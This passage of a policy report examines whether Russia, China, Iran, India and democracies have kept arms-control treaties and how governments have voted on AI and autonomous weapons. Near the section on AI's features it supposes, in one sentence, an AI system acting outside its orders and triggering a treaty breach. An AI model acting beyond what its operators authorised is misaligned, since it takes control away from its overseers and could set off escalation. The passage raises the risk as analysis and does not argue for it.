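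They then control for a state's material resources, income per head and number of neighbours (a proxy for how dangerous its surroundings are), and leave out countries whose economies were too small for a weapons programme to be realistic. In these models, personalist regimes had about five or six times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons. The result holds when they drop North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, the countries that spent longest pursuing them.

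Some of the gap could arise because personalist regimes run such projects badly and so spend more years on them. Way and Weeks therefore also run a test that considers only when programmes started. In its simplest version, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. This evidence is weaker, because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts and some of the results are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

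Pursuing a weapon is different from breaking an agreement. A state that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, did not break it by building them. Way and Weeks cite research by Miller and Sagan which found that democracies' commitments under the treaty were more durable once they had joined. Together, the findings suggest that autocracy alone is a weak predictor of whether a state will want a dangerous technology, that personal rule is a better one, and that democracy may help a state keep a promise it has already made.

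### States sign what they already meant to do

All of these comparisons face a selection problem, because governments choose which agreements to join. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in some technology and 20 want it. A treaty bans it, and 75 of the uninterested states join, along with 5 of the interested ones. The treaty will appear to work very well even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because 75 of its 80 members (94%) will go without the technology, compared with only 5 of the 20 states outside it (25%).

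In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The more an agreement requires, the more its members have to gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement it needs. A good record of compliance with undemanding rules is therefore a poor guide to whether a state would obey a cap on training frontier models.

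Researchers have tried several ways to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. In 2005 Jana von Stein studied a pledge by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain international payments. She modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, so that unmeasured reasons for signing could also explain compliance. She found that the pledge itself did little to constrain governments. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories with similar states that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect.

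Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the same concern in a 2016 study of the NPT. They took account of how inclined each state already was to make treaty commitments, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that a treaty on a dangerous technology can do more than record what its members already wanted. But the finding depends on how well the researchers measured those inclinations, and a government's private wish for a weapon, which matters most, is hard to observe.

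Democracies and autocracies also choose different kinds of agreements, which can distort the comparison between them. In alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, democracies were more likely to promise to consult each other instead of promising to fight, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to help. Such promises are easier to keep, which may explain some of the democracies' better record.

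Autocracies also choose which agreements to join. They have historically joined fewer formal international organisations than democracies, according to *Approaches To Authoritarian Collaboration* (Cottiero, 2024). If they avoid organisations whose rules they would break, their record as members will overstate their general willingness to accept limits. No state has yet had to obey a demanding AI treaty, and neither bias shows how China or the United States would behave under one.

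### Predictions for four kinds of government

The findings are fairly favourable for one-party states. Party officials can hold a leader to account, and other states have treated such governments' threats as seriously as those of democracies. But Way and Weeks count China as personalist under Mao Zedong, though not under Jiang Zemin, who led the country in the 1990s. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018 and has concentrated power in his own hands, so a prediction based on Jiang's China may be too optimistic. The prospects for an agreement could depend more on how far Xi's colleagues can restrain him than on whether China holds elections.

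Personalist regimes are the type most likely to behave as sceptics of AI agreements expect. Russia under Vladimir Putin seems to be one, but the dispute data are little help in testing this because they end in 1999, just as Putin came to power. They also place post-Soviet Russia in a mixed group of regimes that met as little resistance as democracies did.

Iran is harder to classify because it is a theocratic republic, in which clerics stand above an elected president and parliament. In the dispute data, it falls in the same mixed group as Russia, which would suggest that it can make credible threats. Way and Weeks do not class it as personalist either, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they acknowledge that many scholars would. Yet Iran is also among the states in their data that pursued nuclear weapons for a long time, so a government without a single all-powerful ruler can still badly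 want a weapon.

By Leeds's count, elected governments have the better record as allies, but they may change policy after an election, and voters do not always favour restraint. Way and Weeks note that nuclear weapons have often been popular in countries such as India, France and Pakistan, and that one earlier study found democracies more prone to nuclear proliferation. An Indian prime minister who gave up military AI might face similar public pressure. The nuclear findings depend on how much power one person holds, so the dispute over whether India is still a democracy matters less here.

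### How far the data reach

The alliance data that most directly suggest autocracies break agreements more often end in 1944, before India became independent and before the People's Republic of China, the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Russian Federation existed. The data can support a general expectation about nondemocratic states, but they include no promises made by the four governments people usually have in mind.

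States might also gain much more by breaking an AI agreement than by breaking most of the promises in these studies, and so be more tempted to cheat. The nuclear record is the closest comparison for decisions with such high stakes, but it covers fewer than twenty programmes. An average compliance rate can also mislead when a single breach is enough to cause serious harm. If two states each had a 75% chance of keeping a promise, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would keep it would be 56%.

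Finally, researchers can count only the violations they know about. Way and Weeks updated one of their lists of nuclear programmes as new information emerged, and it now shows Egypt pursuing the bomb from 1965 to 1974. If secretive governments hide their violations better, the statistics will make them look more trustworthy than they are. This problem would be worse for AI if a state could train a forbidden model without leaving evidence.

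## How Russia, China, Iran and India behaved under earlier treaties

Individual treaty records show what a government gave up, who checked on it, and what happened after a breach, details that averages hide. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre offer a way to compare such cases, arguing that arms control succeeds when states find it both desirable and feasible.

The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on its military value, weighed against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising governments think it is, and on fear of retaliation in kind. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether governments can keep their own forces to it and detect each other's violations, and how many countries have to take part. Regime type is not among these factors, though Lamberth and Scharre note that domestic institutions can keep a democracy complying for a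 while after its opponent has broken the rules.

### The Soviet Union and Russia

The best historical evidence for sceptics of AI agreements is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined at the start. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

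The Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme even as it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

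Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits ended without any access to its military laboratories. US officials still accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding one too. Soviet inspectors could have discovered that this assumption was wrong. Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

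In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections were central to the treaty. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

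The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. American intelligence officials said that Russia exploited a gap in the rules by testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile one. They said the two kinds of test together allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and its NATO allies later agreed. Russia insisted that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

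The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that inspections helped. Inspectors who visited declared sites might have missed a new missile tested elsewhere. Russia's incentives had also changed. Putin complained in 2007 that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States while Russia's neighbours were building the same kind of missiles.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's caps.

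Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, but both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Because Russia was refusing inspections, the United States had almost no way to confirm Russian compliance. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, though not on a large scale.

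New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both countries keep to its main limits for another year, but Trump never formally responded, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty a bad deal and alleged gross violations. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026). Putin's offer may have been an easy way to look responsible. Because Trump didn't respond, we don't know whether Russia would have kept to the limits.

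Russia's record on chemical weapons shows how a state can comply with most of a treaty and still cheat. International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared. A few months later, according to the British government, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had not declared. Russia denied it. Inspectors can confirm the destruction of declared stocks much more easily than they can find hidden ones.

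### Iran

In a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use a low share, while bombs need about 90%. The deal set Iran's limit at 3.67% (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

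Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as agreed from January 2016 until May 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Their reports found Iran within the main limits, except for two small excesses of heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran kept to the deal for a year after Trump announced the US withdrawal in May 2018.

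Iran then stopped complying in stages, and by February 2021 it was carrying out none of its commitments under the deal. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment. The agency says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran made after inspectors could no longer monitor production. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

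Iran has also failed to meet obligations outside the 2015 deal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it to declare its nuclear material whether or not the United States keeps other promises. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another at Fordow in 2009. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance over these sites.

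Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July. It agreed in September on steps towards letting them back, but cancelled the agreement in November after another board resolution. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency's director attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

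In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. By November the inspectors still couldn't say where the enriched uranium was, or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

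Iran claims that its attackers have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also objects to an American offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work, because it says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman found a similar fear in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Iran may also be hiding something. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Since then, Iran has let them into the Bushehr power station, which poses much less risk of revealing a weapons programme.

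The Iran nuclear deal gives some support to both sides of the AI debate. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and serious limits when it got something in return, which one would not expect from Sacks's reasoning. But it had hidden nuclear work for years before the deal, and it could rebuild its programme once the deal failed because it had kept the knowledge and many of the machines.

### China

China's best-measured treaty breach involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam and that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, ended nearly all permitted production worldwide by 2010. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and it had no inspectors to send to a suspicious factory.

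Atmospheric measurements revealed a breach of the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, when they should have been falling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds had carried the gas. They estimated that the region's annual emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

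Chinese officials at first questioned whether illegal production could be so large, but they also inspected factories and closed illegal ones. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in 2021 that eastern China's annual emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019. That was below the 7,200 tonnes a year they estimated for 2008–2012. Factories had probably also put up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas into foam, from which it will leak slowly.

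No evidence shows that Beijing ordered the production. More likely, companies ignored the ban to save money and local officials failed to stop them. The state seems to have made the companies stop once foreigners published the evidence, contrary to what Dodge and Hochberg would expect. But the gas was worth little to the state and substitutes existed, so China gave up far less by ending production than it would by limiting frontier AI.

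China's record on missile exports is worse. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among states to restrict sales of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. China never joined, but in 1992, after the United States imposed sanctions over its dealings with Pakistan, it promised to follow the guidelines. American intelligence agencies found that Chinese companies kept supplying Pakistan with missiles or parts, and the United States imposed sanctions again in 1993.

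China made fuller promises in 1994 and 2000 and published export controls in 2002. It took a decade of sanctions and bargaining, but China appears to have largely stopped selling complete missiles. The United States has continued to penalise Chinese companies for supplying parts and materials, including to Iran. The regime's members did not admit China when it applied in 2004, partly because they doubted its enforcement of export controls.

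China carried out 45 nuclear tests, the last in July 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia cancelled its ratification in 2023. The treaty has therefore never come into force, but its global network of seismic and other sensors is operating.

In February 2026 US officials accused China of carrying out a small secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the sensor network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The sensors can miss very small explosions, so the lack of a detection doesn't settle the matter. US accusations aren't always well supported. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises an earlier official assessment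 for offering little evidence.

China has also repeatedly refused to discuss reducing nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia, on the grounds that it has far fewer warheads (an estimated 600 to their 4,000 each). The three leaders' declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no arms control talks and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China is still building up its arsenal, and experts expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Since China refuses to freeze its nuclear inferiority, it might well refuse to freeze its position in AI too, as Salib predicts.

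### India

India has never signed the NPT. The treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and it bars every other member from having one. India calls this discriminatory. Joining would also have left India without nuclear weapons while neighboring China, which had defeated it in a 1962 war and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, kept its own.

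India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the explosion peaceful and said it had broken no promise. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg warn that "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries build bombs, and their notes cite a history of India's nuclear programme. India's case supports their warning that cooperation can spread dangerous technology, but India was an elected democracy in 1974, so the case doesn't show that autocracy was the cause.

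India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and then declared a voluntary halt to testing, which it has kept. In a deal that reopened nuclear trade in 2008, it agreed to put its civilian reactors under international inspection but kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

India accepted much more under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and requires every member to destroy its stocks under inspection. India had signed a declaration with Pakistan in 1992 renouncing chemical weapons, but in 1997 it revealed a stockpile of more than 1,000 tonnes. It finished destroying these weapons in 2009, and inspectors confirmed the work.

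India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades but carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty imposes the same ban on every member, and chemical weapons added little to the security of a state that could build nuclear ones. Democracy doesn't explain the difference, because elected Indian governments made both decisions.

### Agreements that democracies have left

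Dodge and Hochberg argue that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on arms control while agreements were in force. Their claim doesn't cover withdrawal, and the United States has often ended agreements it no longer liked.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, in 2002. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, in 2020. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice.

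The United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties after accusing Russia of breaching them. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build the defences that the treaty banned. It abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits.

Other democracies do this too. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as an arms control success, but these countries supported it only while they felt fairly safe.

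Most arms treaties require a state to give several months' notice before it withdraws, which gives other states time to respond. The Soviet Union's rivals had no such warning while it secretly violated the ban on biological weapons for years. A government deciding whether to accept limits on AI has to consider both open withdrawal and secret cheating. If it gives up a project that would take years to restart, a rival's lawful withdrawal could leave it almost as badly placed as a secret breach would.

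### What separates the kept promises from the broken ones

Scored against Lamberth and Scharre's factors, the records look like this:

| Commitment | Value of breaking it | Outside checks | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons | High: a secret weapon that rivals had given up | None | Cheated from the start |
| Soviet Union and Russia: no intermediate-range missiles | Low at first, higher by the 2000s | Inspectors until 2001, then foreign intelligence | Destroyed its missiles, then built a banned one, by NATO's account |
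| Russia: New START caps | Low: a few more warheads | Inspectors until 2020 | Stayed close to the caps, but shut out inspectors |
| Iran: 2015 deal | High: a faster route to a bomb | Frequent inspections | Kept the main limits until a year after the US exit |
| Iran: declare all nuclear material | High | Inspectors and foreign intelligence | Hid sites |
| China: no CFC-11 | Low for the state, higher for some companies | Foreign air monitoring | Companies cheated, then emissions fell |
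| China: limits on missile exports | Moderate: income and influence | Foreign intelligence | Broke early promises, then improved |
| China: no nuclear tests | Moderate: better warheads | Global sensor network | No confirmed test since 1996 |
| India: no chemical weapons | Low | Inspectors | Declared and destroyed its stock |

Compliance goes with low value in most of these cases, which fits Lamberth and Scharre's conclusion that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that governments have largely given up chemical weapons but not the far more terrible nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are so useful politically.

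The value of what a treaty restricts doesn't fully explain whether a state complies. Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal even though it restricted a very valuable option. Iran was getting something in return, and inspectors were likely to catch cheating at the declared sites, though Iran's hidden sites show the limits of those checks.

A state's compliance also depends on how the other side behaves. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Iran's conduct after 2018 roughly fits this pattern. So does the end of the INF Treaty, which the United States left in response to an alleged Russian breach.

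These judgements of value are rough, though, and analysts may call a weapon unimportant just because a state gave it up. The cases are also few and, like the statistics on treaty-keeping, include only discovered violations.

### Dodge and Hochberg's reading of the same history

Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union and later Russia had an "extremely poor track record of compliance". The biological programme, the 9M729 missile and the undeclared nerve agent all support this claim. The Soviet Union also violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States detected it by satellite in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down.

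An agreement can be useful even if one party breaks it decades later. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under inspection. The treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe at the end of the Cold War and kept them out for about a quarter of a century. Russia also kept to New START's caps for years.

Their other main example, Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, is a poor fit for an argument about autocracy. Germany began breaking the treaty's military limits under the Weimar Republic, an elected government, long before Hitler took power in 1933. In the 1920s its army secretly trained pilots and tested tanks and poison gas at bases in the Soviet Union. A British newspaper and a member of the German parliament exposed the cooperation in 1926. Free newspapers and an elected parliament made the cheating easier to detect, as some of the models would predict.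 The scandal helped bring down the cabinet, but the secret training continued until 1933.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they limited, while a cheating adversary went on learning. This fits biological weapons fairly well, since the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States had closed its own. But the INF Treaty and New START gave American inspectors regular access to Soviet and Russian missile sites, so the argument doesn't fit those treaties.

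Skeptics therefore have good reason to fear cheating when a treaty bans something valuable and provides no way to check compliance. But the record does not support their broader conclusion that agreements with such states achieve nothing.

### Which of these features AI shares

A limit on frontier AI would have several features that made past agreements fail. Governments expect AI to be extremely valuable, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that its reputation as a "game-changing" technology could discourage restraint. It is also a general-purpose technology, so banning it outright would be like banning industrialisation. Lamberth and Scharre think states could still limit particular military uses, as governments once restricted exploding bullets without banning chemistry.

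Even a narrow limit needs a clear definition, which is hard to write for a technology that is still changing. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, released the gas from canisters instead, which the ban technically allowed. A limit on the compute used to train AI models could become outdated in a similar way. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If progress continued at that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could get the equivalent of sixteen times as much compute after three years.

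Compliance with limits on AI is also harder to check. Iran needed years to build and run thousands of centrifuges, but a military could change the software in a weapon soon after inspectors left. A rival probably could not tell whether a state was following a rule about the role of AI in nuclear command. The Shenzhen promise of human control is just as hard to check, so it resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than New START.

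More inspection might not solve this, because it can also expose a state's secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online publication on strategy, adds that attempts to protect those secrets leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can exploit.

Some conditions favour limits on AI. The Cold War treaties were easier to negotiate because only two superpowers had to agree. Lamberth and Scharre expect a general agreement on AI to need many countries, but a cap on frontier training would mostly concern the United States and China for now. Training also requires chips, which governments can control more easily than software because they are physical objects. Those controls could work even if some chips got through, because anyone cheating would need a great many. Governments have sometimes found it easier to ban weapons before their forces depended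 on them, as they did with blinding lasers, though this advantage shrinks as armies adopt AI.

An AI system could also break a rule that its owners meant to keep. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. An AI system that acted outside its orders could cause a similar breach, and the other side would have to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

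## How governments have voted, signed and negotiated on AI

Governments have not agreed on any treaty that caps the training of AI models or requires inspections of it. So far they have voted on resolutions, signed summit declarations and argued about whether to start negotiating.

### Votes at the United Nations

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. Members vote on a draft in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again in the full Assembly a few weeks later. The totals differ a little because some delegations miss one of the votes.

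Since 2023, UN members have voted every year on resolutions about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. None of the resolutions restricts any weapon. In 2023, members called the problem urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. In 2024, they arranged talks in New York open to every state. In 2025, they urged the states already discussing these weapons in Geneva to finish a list of possible rules, "with a view to future negotiations".

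In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI in armed forces. One arranged informal meetings in Geneva on military AI in general. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced it asked for three days of meetings in 2026 and said the sponsors did not presume "a fixed endpoint". The other resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI.

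| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | China | Russia | Iran | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee vote) | 164, 5, 8 | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Against |
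| Military AI, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | For or absent | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Not against | Against | Not against | Not against | Against |

The lists of opponents and abstainers come from the United Nations record of the committee vote for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) for 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) for 2025. A state on neither list voted in favour or did not vote. For the nuclear resolution, the UN summary lists only the nine opponents.

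Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. In committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign's latest count, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is apparently from the committee vote of autumn 2026.

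Russia is the only one of the five states that voted against every text. According to the United Nations record, its delegate said in 2023 that Russia would also vote against four individual paragraphs. Iran abstained on every autonomous weapons resolution and on the one about military AI. China abstained on autonomous weapons each year but did not oppose or abstain on military AI. India first opposed, then abstained, and by 2025 did neither. So the four governments that people often group together when predicting refusal of limits on AI have not voted the same way.

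Most autocracies support these texts. In the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, thirteen states voted against or abstained. V-Dem classes nine of them as autocracies and four (Argentina, Israel, Poland and the United States) as democracies. It counts about ninety autocracies in total, a few of them territories without a UN seat. Sixteen UN members, both autocracies and democracies, did not vote. Even if all sixteen had been autocracies, about sixty autocracies would have voted in favour. Autocracies were roughly twice as likely as democracies to vote against or abstain, but few states of either kind did so.

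Military circumstances seem to explain the exceptions better. The abstainers in 2024 included Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, whose elected governments fear a Russian attack. Human Rights Watch observed that many of the states that opposed or abstained were investing heavily in military AI.

Governments split on the nuclear command vote largely by whether they have nuclear weapons. Six of the nine opponents have them: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution. Britain, France and the United States opposed it even though they had declared in 2022 that humans would stay in control of their own decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the resolution demanded. A government can vote against a text because it dislikes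 the wording or does not want the UN to deal with the subject at all.

### The American reversal

The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It also voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). In 2025 it voted against all of that year's three texts. Its delegation said the one on military AI risked leading to a global regime for "centralized control over a critical technology", although its main new provision was three days of informal meetings.

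Klare connects the change to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI. Later votes fit this explanation. In February 2026, for example, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the members chosen for a new UN scientific panel on AI, while China and Russia voted in favour.

The reversal counts against explaining resistance to limits by regime type, because the United States was a democracy both when it voted for these texts and when it voted against them. V-Dem did lower it from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, the year it changed its vote. But it still elects its leaders, and Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution without any such change. A new president is the simpler explanation. It also fits research on alliances, which finds that governments become less reliable when a leader with different domestic backers takes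 over.

The US government's reasons are also close to those people attribute to autocracies. It expects to gain from AI, distrusts outside control and does not want to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg's general claim, that great powers resist any framework that would limit their relative standing, fits this conduct better than their specific claim about the rule of law.

### Summit declarations

Governments have also signed declarations at two series of AI summits. The first series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, signed a declaration along with the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but accepted no limits.

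At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, as did India, the co-host. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration that set no limits on AI models.

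The second series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), concerns armed forces. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year before. About sixty states, including the United States and China but not India, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China or India, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the proposed principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

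China signed in The Hague but refused in Seoul, which suggests that it became more reluctant as the text became more specific, though two summits are limited evidence. The United States also went from signing to refusing, a little later. In 2023 it had written its own political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states joined, but China, Russia, Iran and India did not. Governments seem most willing to sign texts that they wrote themselves or that require nothing new of them. India, whose status as a democracy is disputed, has been at least as wary of declarations on military AI as China has.

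### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks that came closest to a binding rule were about autonomous weapons, which members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed for more than a decade. The treaty bans or restricts weapons that governments consider excessively harmful or indiscriminate, and its 128 member states can add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

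Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. At a March meeting of the treaty's expert group, the number of states willing to negotiate from its draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group agreed on a text in early September, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text set out "elements for an instrument" without specifying what kind of instrument.

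Members then had to decide what to do with these elements at a review conference, which they hold every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to negotiate, within one year, a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that some states had obstructed earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, and that few people were willing to preside over the conference. The Eastern European states gave up their turn, the Non-Aligned Movement then had no candidate, and a Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, took the job.

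Russia had also raised its main procedural complaint in advance. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate objected to observers, including regional organisations, that make "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states. He accepted the usual rules for that meeting only and said this set no precedent, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

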